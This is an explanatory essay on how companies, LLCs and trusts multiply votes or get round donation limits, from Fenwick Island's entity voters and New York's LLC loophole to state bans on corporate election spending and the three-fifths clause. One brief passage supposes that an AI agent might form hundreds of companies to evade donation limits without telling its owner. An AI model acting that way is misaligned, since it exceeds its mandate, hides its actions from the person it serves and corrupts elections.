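The City of London, the capital's old financial district, has about 8,600 residents and several hundred thousand workers. Under an Act of 2002, businesses with premises there can appoint voters for its local elections. A firm with up to nine workers appoints one voter. A larger firm appoints one for every five workers up to fifty, and then one more for every further fifty.

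| Workers | Voters if they work for one company | Voters if they work for companies of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 11 | 20 |
| 500 | 19 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 109 | 1,000 |

A large firm could therefore gain voters by splitting up, but each company would need premises in the City, and each voter would need a working connection with the company. Few banks would reorganise themselves to win a seat on a local council, and because the ballot is secret, a bank that appoints 109 voters can't count on all their votes.

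In Northern Ireland, company votes depended on property rather than staff. In council elections, a company could appoint one voter for every £10 of its premises' rateable value (an official estimate of yearly rent), up to six voters. Lodgers and adults living with their parents usually had no council vote at all. In the 1960s about a quarter of the people who could vote for Northern Ireland's parliament couldn't vote for their local council, and this exclusion mattered far more than the company votes. The civil rights movement, marching for "one man, one vote", objected to both. The government promised in November 1968 to abolish company votes, and the next year it agreed to end the householder restriction on council voting.

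In 2014 the parliament of New South Wales gave businesses, whatever their size, two votes each in City of Sydney council elections and required the council to enrol them. Critics saw this as an attempt to unseat the lord mayor, Clover Moore, but she won again in 2016 with an increased share of the vote. The law had created many new votes, but they belonged to separate shopkeepers, landlords and firms who had no reason to vote alike. The state's parliament repealed the rules in 2023, and businesses again have to apply for a single vote, as they do elsewhere in the state.

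Companies have had more power in Hong Kong, because they help to elect its legislature. Some members represent industries and professions through *functional constituencies*, and in several of these the voters are companies and associations. Each appoints a representative to vote for it. One person can't represent two companies in the same constituency, but a business group with several qualifying subsidiaries can appoint a different employee to vote for each one.

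In 2021 China's government rewrote Hong Kong's electoral system. Companies must now operate for three years after qualifying before they can vote, so nobody can gain votes by setting up companies just before an election. The same reform gave 40 of the legislature's 90 seats to an Election Committee, and replaced many of the individuals who had helped choose that committee with organisations. The number of people and organisations entitled to choose its members fell from more than 250,000 to about 8,000, and a government that can put pressure on so few selected voters has little need to create new ones.

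### Thirty-one votes in Newark

Delaware has given businesses more voting rights than any other American state, as Nissenbaum (2026) reports in *In Delaware, corporations can vote in local elections*. It had over 2.1 million active business entities in 2024, about four for every person who voted in that year's general election, according to figures in the *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2026) of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Delaware, a civil rights organisation.

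When Newark, Delaware, held a referendum on city borrowing in 2018, one man in the property business voted 31 times, each time on behalf of a different company. The city treated each company as a separate property owner with its own vote, so he did not need to forge or hide anything. According to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, officials banned such voting after the episode came to light in 2019.

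In 2023, the council of Seaford, a small city in southern Delaware, narrowly voted to let companies and trusts vote in city elections. The state legislature had to approve this change to the city's charter. The House of Representatives passed it, but the Senate never voted on it. A bill to bar artificial entities from voting in any municipal election, reproduced by the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, also failed to become law.

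### Fenwick Island's charter

Neither bill affected the towns where companies could already vote. Spotlight Delaware lists five where companies can vote for mayors or councils: Bethel, Dagsboro, Dewey Beach, Henlopen Acres and Fenwick Island.

Fenwick Island is a beach resort with about 400 full-time residents. Non-residents who own property have been able to vote there since the town was incorporated in 1953. In 2008 the General Assembly amended the charter to let corporations, partnerships, trusts and limited liability companies (LLCs) vote as well. These voters include a 65-room hotel. An entity must be registered in Delaware and own property in the town by 1 March, about five months before the August election. It votes through an adult U.S. citizen who holds its notarised power of attorney.

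In October 2025 the register listed 214 entities, about 12 per cent of all voters. That implies nearly 1,800 voters in total, more than four times the number of full-time residents. Most voters must therefore be human owners of second homes, and the entities are a small addition to an electorate that was already mostly non-resident.

However, entities cast 109 votes at the 2024 election, about 23 per cent of the total. If the register was about the same size then, about half of the entities voted, compared with less than a quarter of the humans registered in their own names.

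In its defence, the Town of Fenwick Island says that these entities are mostly family arrangements. Its *Appellee's Answering Brief* (2026) says the overwhelming majority are trusts. People often put a holiday home in a trust so that their children can inherit it more easily, and it seems harsh to take away their vote for doing so. Mayor Natalie Magdeburger, in a statement published by the town's law firm, Brockstedt Mandalas Federico, argued that owners who pay the town's taxes and obey its ordinances should have a say in who governs them. A trust can also leave its owners with fewer votes, because a couple who own a house in their own names can have two, while a single trust that owns the same house has one.

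But a town can protect these families without giving trusts a vote. In nearby Rehoboth Beach, if a person puts a home into a revocable trust and also manages that trust, the charter treats that person as the owner, so the person votes and the trust does not. This is an attribution rule, like the one the U.S. Congress applied to bank shares in 1819, so a person with five trusts still has only one vote.

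### Does "one person/entity, one vote" stop splitting?

Fenwick's charter says officials should interpret its voting rules according to the principle of "one person/entity, one vote". For example, under the charter, a resident who also owns property has one vote, and so does a voter who owns several parcels of land.

Both examples concern a single voter with more than one claim to vote, not a single owner with more than one company. Each company is a separate owner in law, so each can claim its own vote. The ACLU also points out that the charter does not limit how many entities can vote through one parcel or set a minimum share that each must own.

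| Who owns the property | Votes |
|---|---|
| One person owns one house and lives in it | 1 |
| One person owns three houses | 1 |
| One company owns three houses | 1 |
| Three companies with the same owner have one house each | 3 |
| Ten companies with the same owner share one house | 10 |

The last two rows assume that each company appoints a different agent. This matters because, according to Spotlight Delaware, a person can vote only once in a Fenwick election, whether as a resident or for an entity. That rule would have stopped the man in Newark from casting 31 votes himself, but not from sending 31 employees to cast them.

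The 2024 election shows what such a scheme might cost. Four candidates stood for three seats, and the third-placed candidate beat the fourth by 55 votes. To reverse that result, a controller would have needed 56 extra votes for the fourth-placed candidate and none for the third. At an assumed $500 each for fees, taxes and paperwork, 56 companies would have cost $28,000. The controller would also have needed to put the companies' names on a deed by 1 March and find 56 adult citizens who weren't already voting in Fenwick.

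Those 56 people are the main obstacle, because they would vote in secret and some might tell a newspaper or refuse to take part. The rule that a human must cast each ballot therefore makes it much harder to multiply votes through companies, even though the charter has no rule on common ownership. An AI system could fill in the forms for a thousand companies in an afternoon, but someone would still have to find a thousand people to cast the companies' votes.

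The law does put some pressure on those people to obey. A human who votes for herself can vote as she likes, but a company's agent owes it duties. The ACLU of Delaware's *Appellant's Reply Brief* (2026) argues that the vote therefore belongs to the entity. The town replies that only humans cast ballots in Fenwick, so there is no other class of voter. Only humans do enter the polling station, but an agent who votes there may still be carrying out the company's decision.

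None of this shows that anyone in Fenwick has split a house among companies to gain votes. The ACLU objects to what the rules allow and has not alleged fraud.

### Property and the vote in U.S. law

The U.S. Supreme Court has decided several cases about whether property can entitle its owner to a vote. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), which required states to draw legislative districts with roughly equal populations, the Court wrote that "legislators represent people, not trees or acres". In 1968 it applied the same principle to local governments with general powers.

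*Kramer v. Union Free School District* (1969) concerned a New York law that let only parents and people who owned or rented taxable property vote in some school elections. Morris Kramer, a bachelor who lived with his parents, therefore had no vote at all in those elections. The Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling reason for its rule and that the rule closely fits that reason. New York's rule failed this test because it excluded people like Kramer who cared about the schools, while including others who might not.

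The Court then made an exception for bodies with narrow purposes. *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973) concerned a California district that stored and supplied water for farms. Only landowners, including companies, could vote, and they had one vote for every $100 of assessed land value. One company, J. G. Boswell, had 37,825 votes, enough to choose a majority of the board. The Court upheld the system because the district did little except manage water, and the landowners paid for the district's work.

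In his dissent, Justice William Douglas described what happened when the area flooded in 1969. The board declined to send floodwater into a lake basin where Boswell was growing crops, and other land flooded instead. The residents whose homes were at risk had no vote. Even a body with a narrow purpose can make decisions that greatly affect people who own no land.

*Ball v. James* (1981) extended the exception further. An Arizona water district gave landowners votes according to their acreage, but it also sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people. The Court upheld the voting system five to four, because it considered the electricity business secondary to supplying water.

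Fenwick Island is an ordinary town with general powers, so under *Kramer* it almost certainly couldn't restrict the vote to property owners. But it has added other voters without shutting out any residents, and the Supreme Court has said much less about that.

Lower courts have disagreed about how strictly to review rules that let non-resident owners vote. In 1986 a federal court in Maryland struck down such a rule in the town of North Beach, where non-resident owners made up 11 per cent of voters. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that even a substantial interest in how the town was run did not justify including them. Many other courts have used the much more lenient *rational basis* test, under which a rule survives if it has some reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose. In 2009 Delaware's attorney general called the precedents for using this test on non-resident voting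 "overwhelming".

A rule can fail even the gentler test. Chattanooga, Tennessee, let non-residents vote if they owned property in the city, however little it was worth. A federal court struck the rule down in *Brown v. Board of Commissioners* (1989) because owners of trivial amounts of property had no substantial interest in how the city was run. A more careful rule in Mountain Village, Colorado, let non-resident owners vote only if they held at least half of the title to a property, and it barred artificial entities from voting. A federal appeals court upheld this rule in 1997, partly because owners couldn't multiply votes by dividing a property into small shares.

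Mountain Village's minimum share limits how many voters can qualify through one property. Each must own at least half of it, so at most two can qualify, whereas a minimum of a tenth would allow up to ten. Fenwick has no minimum, so ownership there puts no limit on the number of voters per property.

### The ruling of May 2026

The ACLU sued Fenwick Island in December 2025 under a clause in Delaware's constitution that reads, in full, "All elections shall be free and equal." It alleged *vote dilution*, which means making some people's votes less effective without stopping them from voting. Fenwick's government has general powers over its residents, and most of those powers have nothing to do with the special interests of a company or trust. The ACLU argued that adding such voters weakens the residents' power to choose their own government. It also noted that the entities cast 109 votes in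 2024, more than the 55-vote margin between the last winner and the loser.

Judge Craig Karsnitz dismissed the case on 26 May 2026. He explained in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) that an election is "free" when nobody interferes with voters through fraud, force, bribery or similar means. The ACLU had not alleged any such interference. An election is "equal" when every ballot has the same effect on the result. In Fenwick, every human and every entity has one vote, and officials count all the votes the same way.

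The judge also presumed that the charter was constitutional, because the General Assembly had approved it. He said the ACLU could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the charter couldn't be constitutional in any circumstances. He noted that Delaware's business laws already define companies and trusts as "persons", and that the state lets entities vote in some other elections, including votes on whether land should join Wilmington. He left open whether the constitution requires or forbids votes for entities in general, and said that policy questions belonged to the legislature.

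The judge's account of equality covers only the weight of each ballot. Delaware's Supreme Court had struck down unequal weights in 1974, when the city of Dover tried to weight votes on annexing land by the value of each voter's property. A town that gave one owner 31 votes for his 31 buildings would probably lose in court for the same reason. But if the owner put each building in a separate company, there would be 31 voters with one vote each. This arrangement would pass the judge's test, even though the same man controlled all 31 votes.

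Karsnitz had a better answer to the claim about the 2024 result. He called the claim speculative because the ACLU hadn't shown that entities vote differently from anyone else. If each of the 109 entity voters had backed exactly one of the two candidates at the margin, they would have had to split at least 83 to 26 in favour of the winner to change the result. Voters could also support both candidates or neither, which would have required an even more lopsided split among the rest. Family trusts might not vote like that, and although a group of companies with one owner easily could, the ACLU had named no such group.

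On appeal, the ACLU objected that a court shouldn't demand this much proof so early in a case. At that stage a plaintiff normally only has to make plausible allegations, and can gather evidence later. The objection seems fair, especially since the best evidence of common control would be in company records that the public usually can't see.

Judge Karsnitz begins the ruling with the question of what a person is and quotes a long answer from the magazine *Philosophy Now*. Its writer observes that legal personhood depends on legal recognition and mentions a humanoid robot that received Saudi Arabian citizenship. Near the end, Karsnitz calls the idea of large corporations "or even HAL" (the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*) controlling a small town "frightening and the stuff of science fiction".

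He did not need to explain why HAL couldn't vote in Fenwick, since the charter requires a human to cast every ballot. But most of his reasoning would still apply if the General Assembly removed that requirement and gave each AI instance a vote. Each resident would still have one vote, equal in weight to an instance's. A court would presume the law constitutional and could describe it as an expansion of the franchise. A judge faced with a million instances might well find a reason to object, but it would have to be something other than unequal weight.

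### The pause and the proposed amendment

The ACLU appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in June. The court first agreed to expedite the case so that it could rule before Fenwick's election on 1 August, but the town cancelled the election because too few candidates came forward. Outside groups, including the Campaign Legal Center (2026) and Free Speech For People (2026), submitted arguments supporting the ACLU. The judges heard the case on 23 September. On 13 November they paused it to give the legislature time to consider a constitutional amendment, according to the ACLU of Delaware's timeline.

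The amendment, set out in the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 430* (2026), would allow only natural persons to vote in any election in the state. The General Assembly passed it on 30 June, but the next General Assembly must approve it too, because an amendment in Delaware needs two-thirds majorities in both houses of two successive legislatures. It doesn't go to a referendum. According to the Delaware House Democrats' *House Passes Legislation to Strengthen the Democratic Process in the First State* (2026), Representative Kerri Evelyn Harris, one of the amendment's sponsors, argued that governments get their legitimacy from the consent of human beings. She acknowledged that some opponents would want towns to decide for themselves.

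Both sides have tried to use the amendment in court. The town says that if Delaware has to change its constitution to ban entity voting, the constitution can't already ban it. The ACLU answers that legislators sometimes write existing rights into a constitution to make them safer, and gives same-sex marriage as an example. Courts decide what a constitution means, so the legislature's vote can't settle the question, but it does give the judges a good reason to wait.

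Waiting for the amendment may let the entities vote again. Fenwick's next election is due in August 2027, and the ACLU warned in its September brief that legislators might not hold the second vote on the amendment until June 2028. The amendment could also fail that vote, as an earlier Delaware amendment on postal voting did after passing the previous legislature.

If the amendment succeeds, it will end votes for companies and trusts throughout Delaware. It would also exclude AI systems because they aren't natural persons, although that isn't its main purpose. Under the amendment, a town could easily make up for the loss of a family trust's vote by adopting Rehoboth Beach's rule, which lets the human behind the trust vote instead.

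It wouldn't stop the older trick of dividing land among people. Fenwick's charter gives a vote to every adult citizen who owns property in the town, in a clause that sets no minimum share for humans either. An owner could put fifty friends on the deed to a beach house, each with a fiftieth, much as an eighteenth-century squire divided a farm among his servants. A minimum share like Mountain Village's would prevent this, but Fenwick might not be free to adopt one. Under a Delaware statute, municipalities that let non-residents vote can't use their ordinary power of charter amendment to limit that right, so the General Assembly would probably have to make the change.

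## Companies, donation limits and election spending

A company doesn't need a vote to influence an election, because it can give money to candidates or pay for its own advertisements. Many governments limit how much each donor may give, to keep rich donors from buying a candidate's loyalty. But a limit per donor gives rich donors a reason to create more donors.

Suppose the limit is $5,000 per donor and a developer wants to give a candidate $100,000. He can give only $5,000 in his own name, but if he also has nineteen companies and the law counts each as a separate donor, he can give the full amount. The East India Company's voting rule had the same weakness.

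It helps that a new company has no money until somebody puts some in, whereas a new company that can vote gives its creator an extra vote. A rich donor can get around the limit by splitting a gift, but this doesn't give him more to spend.

### New York's LLC loophole

A limited liability company (LLC) protects its owners from the company's debts, as a corporation does, but can pay tax like a partnership. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigned against the loophole, Wyoming created the form in 1977 after an oil company lobbied for it. New York allowed LLCs in 1994, but its legislature, by oversight or by choice, did not specify how election law should treat them. In January 1996 the State Board of Elections decided that an LLC was neither a corporation nor a partnership and should count as an individual.

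According to State of Elections (2015), a law school blog, an LLC could give a single candidate up to $60,800, while a corporation could give only $5,000 in total. Anyone with several LLCs could give up to $60,800 through each.

Glenwood Management, a property developer headed by Leonard Litwin, gave Governor Andrew Cuomo $800,000 through 19 LLCs, an average of about $42,000 each. It also gave millions of dollars to other New York candidates and committees in both parties, according to ProPublica's *Cuomo Has Raised Millions Through Loophole He Pledged to Close*. Another developer, Breslin Realty, controlled 22 LLCs that gave to campaigns. Type Investigations' *The LLC Loophole* (2018) traced over half a million dollars in donations over four years to the building where Breslin had its offices. Most of that money was linked to the firm, but none of it came from Breslin Realty itself.

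Glenwood probably hadn't set up its companies to make donations. Newsday's *Leonard Litwin, one of New York's biggest political spenders* points out that developers usually put each building in a separate LLC, and Newsday found 27 Glenwood-related entities that had given money, many named after streets. Similarly, the man who voted 31 times in Newark already had his companies when he discovered that they could vote. The loophole was especially cheap for the property industry because its companies already existed, whereas a dentist who wanted to donate through 19 companies would have had to create most of them.

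Officials could also have quickly worked out who was behind the companies, but they had no legal reason to. Common Cause New York, a campaign group, noticed that Glenwood's LLCs were all registered at the same address.

By 2014, LLCs were giving more than $19 million a year to New York candidates, parties and committees, four times as much as in 2002, according to a lawsuit reported by Courthouse News. The people who could have stopped this often received the money themselves. Common Cause found that one legislator had received $101,000 from Glenwood, almost 94 per cent of it through LLCs, while a bill to close the loophole was pending. Glenwood's lobbyists also worked on such bills.

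In 2015, the Board of Elections refused to change its opinion. Opponents sued, but in 2018 an appeals court dismissed a challenge because the challengers lacked *standing*, the personal stake required to sue. One judge wrote a long dissent, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Attempt to Contest the NYS Board of Elections’ Failure* (2018). Democrats won control of the state Senate that November, and the legislature closed the loophole in January 2019.

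### What the 2019 law changed

The new law cut each LLC's limit to $5,000 a year across all candidates, the same as a corporation's. *Change in New York Campaign Finance Laws* describes the law's new attribution rule, which also counts an LLC's gift against its owners' personal limits, in proportion to each owner's share of the company.

The table shows why the second change matters more. It uses the limits that applied in 2015 and lists the most that one person could give one candidate in a year, including gifts from LLCs that the person wholly owned.

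| LLCs owned | LLCs count as individuals | $5,000 cap only | Cap and attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,800 | $60,800 | $60,800 |
| 1 | $121,600 | $65,800 | $60,800 |
| 19 | $1,216,000 | $155,800 | $60,800 |
| 1,000 | $60,860,800 | $5,060,800 | $60,800 |

The lower cap reduces what an owner gains by splitting donations among companies, but with enough companies he can still give as much as he likes. Attributing the companies' donations to their owner removes that gain, however many companies he has.

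New York's rule does so only for companies that he owns outright, because it divides a company's gift among the owners by their shares, regardless of who decided to make it. Someone who owns a tenth of an LLC but runs it can direct a $5,000 gift and use up only $500 of his own limit. The other $4,500 counts against the limits of his fellow owners, who may never have heard of the candidate.

Each LLC must also tell the state who its direct and indirect owners are and how much each one owns. The bill, published by the State of New York, sets the deadline at 31 December of the year in which the LLC spends the money. Elections are in November, so the public may not find out who was behind a gift until after voting.

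The law also left owners other ways to give. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Governor Approves Legislation Restricting LLC Political Contributions* explains that the $5,000 cap doesn't cover gifts to committees that spend independently of candidates, or to parties' "housekeeping" accounts, which pay for things like offices and staff. An owner who could no longer send a candidate $800,000 through 19 companies could send money to one of these committees or accounts instead. A fall in gifts from LLCs after 2019 therefore wouldn't by itself show that their owners had less influence.

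### The federal rules

The federal government had dealt with most of these tricks earlier. In 1907 Congress banned corporations from contributing to federal campaigns. A corporation may still run a *political action committee* (PAC), which collects voluntary donations from people such as its managers and shareholders and gives them to candidates.

The ban would do little if a company could give its managers bonuses and have them donate the money. Federal law therefore forbids donating in another person's name or knowingly letting one's own name be used this way. Donors who only lend their names play the same role as fictitious voters. The writer Dinesh D'Souza pleaded guilty in 2014 to donating in other people's names, after he had them give $20,000 to a Senate candidate and paid them back. President Trump later pardoned him.

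Congress also had to stop companies from multiplying their PACs. A well-established PAC can give a candidate $5,000 per election, so a company with ten subsidiaries could otherwise set up ten PACs and give $50,000. PACs that the same company sets up or controls must share one limit, so the ten can give only $5,000 between them.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these rules, treated LLCs much as New York did until 1999. The Brennan Center's *Loophole Allows Wealthy Contributors to Bypass Limits, Donate Millions in State Elections* notes that federal law now treats them as corporations or partnerships. An LLC that pays tax as a corporation can't contribute. If an LLC pays tax as a partnership, its gift counts against both its own limit and its members' limits. If one person owns an LLC and it doesn't pay tax as a corporation, its gift counts as that person's.

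| Federal rule | Trick it blocks | What officials must find out |
|---|---|---|
| No contributions from corporations | Funding a campaign from company money | Whether the money belonged to the company |
| One limit for related PACs | Setting up a PAC in every subsidiary | Which companies have the same parent |
| LLC gifts count against members | Giving through many LLCs | Who owns each LLC, and how much of it |
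| No giving in another's name | Repaying friends or employees | Who really supplied the money |

A campaign usually can't answer any of these questions by looking at a cheque. Officials can't always answer them either, because many American states let people form companies without naming the owners in a public record. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The exemption, though unrelated to campaign finance, left officials without a national list that would have made it much easier to attribute companies' donations to their owners.

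### If AI agents opened the companies

In the 2026 federal elections, an individual can give a candidate up to $3,500 per election. At that limit, giving $1 million takes 286 donors. If an AI agent formed 286 companies at $500 each, the price assumed for Fenwick Island, the fees would come to $143,000. The owner could use the same companies again for other candidates.

Perfect attribution would make this pointless, since all 286 gifts would count against one person's limit. Officials would have to trace ownership through every layer. If a woman owns 60 per cent of company A, and A owns half of company B, then 30 per cent of B's gifts count as hers. An agent could build a chain with a hundred links, but a regulator's software could multiply the shares just as easily if every link were accurately recorded.

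False records are the harder problem. An agent could put the companies in the names of people who had agreed to lend them for a fee, and the arithmetic would then lead to the wrong people. Regulators would do better to ask factual questions like those that exposed Scotland's fictitious voters, starting with who supplied the money. (Companies that an AI runs without any human members are harder still.)

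Another weakness of the ban on giving in another's name is that it depends on what people knew. If an owner tells an agent to help candidate A as much as it can, and the agent forms the companies without telling him, the owner could truthfully say he never asked for them. An attribution rule could avoid this argument by counting everything an agent gives as its owner's gift, whatever the owner knew. That seems fair for a spending limit, though it would be harsh to imprison people on that basis.

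An owner who copies an agent a million times doesn't get any more money to donate, unless the copies earn it. The money for their donations has to come from somewhere, so officials could check bank records, an advantage they wouldn't have with votes. Those records are likely to be a better guide to who is behind a gift than any count of agents or companies.

### *Citizens United* and unlimited spending

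All these rules cover money that donors give to candidates. They don't limit independent spending, such as on advertisements that a candidate had no part in planning. Federal law used to bar corporations from this kind of election spending too. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, challenged the law because it wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries.

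In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that corporations may spend as much as they like on elections, as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The ruling left the 1907 ban on corporate contributions in place. Two months later, a federal appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that groups that only spend independently may accept donations of any size. These groups became known as *super PACs*.

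Super PACs can accept unlimited donations, so a donor has no need to pose as many donors. Donors can still use companies to hide where money came from. TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026) explains that super PACs have to name their donors, but a donor can give to a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret, and the nonprofit can then give to the super PAC.

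The majority in *Citizens United* defended corporate speech partly on the grounds that voters should be free to hear an argument and judge it for themselves, whoever pays for it. The majority also thought that independent spending was unlikely to corrupt a candidate who hadn't asked for it. Another argument for corporate speech is that people do much of their political speaking through organisations, and most organisations of any size are corporations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued Hawaii over a new law in September, and its *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) stressed that the law would silence nonprofits and trade associations as well as businesses.

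Justice John Paul Stevens answered in dissent that corporations can't vote or run for office, that foreigners may control them, and that their interests may conflict with those of voters. Monica Youn, then a lawyer at the Brennan Center, wrote in 2010 that the ruling displaced "the rightful role of voters". More recently, *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii’s innovative solution*, by the anti-corruption group CREW, argues that the safeguards the Court relied on have failed. Secret donations are the clearest example, since the Court had assumed the public would know who was paying.

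Each side is right about a different kind of corporation. A nonprofit with 10,000 members can pay for speech that none of them could afford alone, while a shell company with one owner adds no speaker, because the owner could already speak without it.

### Montana and Hawaii withdraw the power to spend

States have recently tried to get around *Citizens United* by changing the powers they give corporations. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that a state could withhold the power to spend on politics, because corporations have only the powers that state law gives them and no court has ever said a state must give them this one.

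Hawaii was the first to try, with Act 11, signed in May 2026. Under the law, the powers of corporations, LLCs, partnerships and similar entities don't include spending money to influence elections. It also covers companies from other states that do business in Hawaii, and takes effect in July 2027 unless a court blocks it. The Chamber of Commerce and a Hawaiian think tank have sued, and as of mid-November a federal judge was still considering their requests to suspend the law, according to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), a page run by the law's supporters.

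Montana's voters passed a similar measure, Initiative 194, on 3 November by 65 per cent to 34. Opponents sued at 11:15 that night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result (The Free Speech Center, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*, 2026). The plaintiffs included the state Republican Party, which isn't a corporation but benefits from corporations' independent spending (Winger, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*, 2026).

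The measure takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court stops it, but the state's attorney general won't defend it. He thinks it infringes free speech, according to *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality* (O'Neil, 2026). The group behind the initiative has asked to defend it instead, according to *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban* (O’Brien, 2026).

Critics regard the approach as a trick with words. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) describes it as reclassifying speech as a "power" that the state can revoke. The objection has some merit, because the same reasoning might let a state revoke a newspaper company's power to publish editorials. Both laws exempt the news media, but if the theory is correct, a later legislature could drop the exemption. The Supreme Court may well have to decide whether the theory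 is correct.

If the laws survive, they will have a practical advantage over attribution, because officials won't need to know who owns a company, only that the spender isn't a human being. Whether an agent formed 286 companies or 286,000, none of them could lawfully spend anything on a Montana election.

The laws wouldn't stop the owner, though, because he could take the money out of his companies and spend it himself. The Supreme Court has protected individuals' independent spending since 1976. The nonprofit with 10,000 members would lose more. If each member had paid $100, the nonprofit could no longer spend that million dollars on an election, while one rich man could still spend ten million.

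### The AI industry's money in 2026

AI systems have no vote, but AI companies and their investors have become large political spenders. The two biggest networks of super PACs they fund are Leading the Future, which gets much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI, and Public First, which favours more regulation and has had money from Anthropic. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's side mainly wants to block state AI laws.

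Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost in June and said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

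The networks were more cautious in the general election. Only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that their biggest bet lost in that state and that most of the Republicans they backed also lost.

These results suggest that spending money is a much less reliable way to gain political weight than creating votes. Advertising only works if it persuades people, and when two rich networks disagree, some of their money cancels out, much as the superiority votes did in James Grant Suttie's election. Money can still influence politicians it is never spent against. Legislators considering an AI bill now know that it could bring election spending against them, and there is no way to tell from election results how many have decided not to write one.

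Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to The Intercept's analysis. Super PACs have no limit, so it didn't need the corporations to get around one. A watchdog group alleges that the practice breaks the FEC's disclosure rules.

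## Extra seats from counted populations and added states

A state or party can gain power in a legislature without buying advertisements or creating voters. When seats are allocated by population, a state gains seats by counting more people, including people it doesn't allow to vote. A party or an empire can also gain seats by having more states when every state has the same number of seats.

### The three-fifths clause

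The U.S. Constitution of 1787 divided seats in the House of Representatives among the states by population. It counted a state's population as all free people, except "Indians not taxed", plus three-fifths of "all other Persons". These other persons were enslaved and could not vote.

From 1793, each state had one representative for every full 33,000 people counted. The table applies that rule to the 1790 census figures in Teaching American History's *All Numbers are as Reported in the 1790 Census*. Virginia had 292,627 enslaved people and Pennsylvania had 3,737.

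| Who counts | Virginia's population | Virginia's seats | Pennsylvania's population | Pennsylvania's seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free people only | 454,983 | 13 | 430,636 | 13 |
| Free people and three-fifths of the enslaved | 630,559 | 19 | 432,878 | 13 |
| Everyone | 747,610 | 22 | 434,373 | 13 |

The two states had nearly the same number of free people, but the clause gave Virginia six more seats. It also gave Virginia 21 presidential electors instead of 15, because each state gets one elector for each of its representatives and senators.

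By the same arithmetic, the six states from Maryland and Kentucky southward had 47 of the 105 House seats. If only free people had counted, they would have had 33 of 90. In the presidential election of 1800, Thomas Jefferson beat John Adams by 73 electors to 65, and at least eleven of Jefferson's came from counting enslaved people. Without the clause Adams would probably have won. (It isn't certain, because two states that split their electors would also have had fewer.)

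Slaveholders wronged people by enslaving them, then gained political power from their numbers and used it to protect slavery. Counting enslaved people in full instead of as three-fifths would have given Virginia's slaveholders three more seats, though many people take the fraction itself to be the insult. Free Black people already counted in full.

The case is relevant to AI only because it shows that people can benefit from a population count when they control those being counted. If a census included AI systems, a company would benefit from making copies just before it was taken.

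### The argument in Philadelphia

The three-fifths ratio began as a rule for sharing costs. In 1783 Congress proposed to divide national expenses among the states by population, so Southerners wanted enslaved people left out of the count and Northerners wanted them included. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Population and Constitution-Making, 1774–1792* (2022), they settled on counting three-fifths of them. Four years later, when the same ratio was going to be used to allocate seats, the two sides swapped positions.

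James Madison's notes, in Teaching American History's *Debates in the Constitutional Convention*, show that delegates struggled to justify the three-fifths compromise on principle. Pierce Butler of South Carolina argued that wealth deserved representation, and that an enslaved worker in his state produced as much of it as a free worker in Massachusetts. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts asked why, in that case, the North's cattle and horses shouldn't count too. James Wilson of Pennsylvania, who had brought the proposal to the Convention, admitted that he couldn't see what justified it. He said that if enslaved people counted as citizens, they should count equally, and if they counted as property, other property should count too. But he thought the need for a compromise had to override this difficulty.

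The National Park Service's *July 9, 1787* records that William Paterson of New Jersey asked whether a Virginian had "a number of votes in proportion to the number of his slaves". Virginia had no such rule, so Paterson saw no reason for Congress to have one. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania said more bluntly, "Are they men? Then make them citizens and let them vote."

Morris and Paterson also warned that the clause would reward states for importing more enslaved people. The Constitution made this worse by preventing Congress from banning the slave trade until 1808. The incentive was real but probably small compared with the profits from the trade. South Carolina imported about 40,000 people in the last four years before the ban, and under the clause they would count as 24,000, too few for one seat.

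On 11 July the delegates voted down a full count of enslaved people by seven states to three, and then three-fifths by six to four. The next day William Davie said that North Carolina would never join the union on terms worse than three-fifths, and that if the Northern states meant to exclude enslaved people altogether, "the business was at an end". Three-fifths passed later that day by six states to two, with two divided. Nobody had answered Wilson's objection, but the Southern delegates had made it believable that they would walk out.

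The delegates attached one safeguard by using the same count to divide *direct taxes* (mainly taxes on land, houses and enslaved people) among the states. The Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 9* explains that this was meant to discourage states from exaggerating their populations, because a state that did so would gain seats but also pay more tax. The same design could discourage padding in other kinds of count, but it works only if the government collects the tax. Congress passed direct-tax acts in 1798, 1813 and 1815 and otherwise relied mostly on taxing trade, as Morris had predicted, so for most of the next seventy years the slaveholding states paid nothing for their extra seats.

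### Counting only citizens or voters

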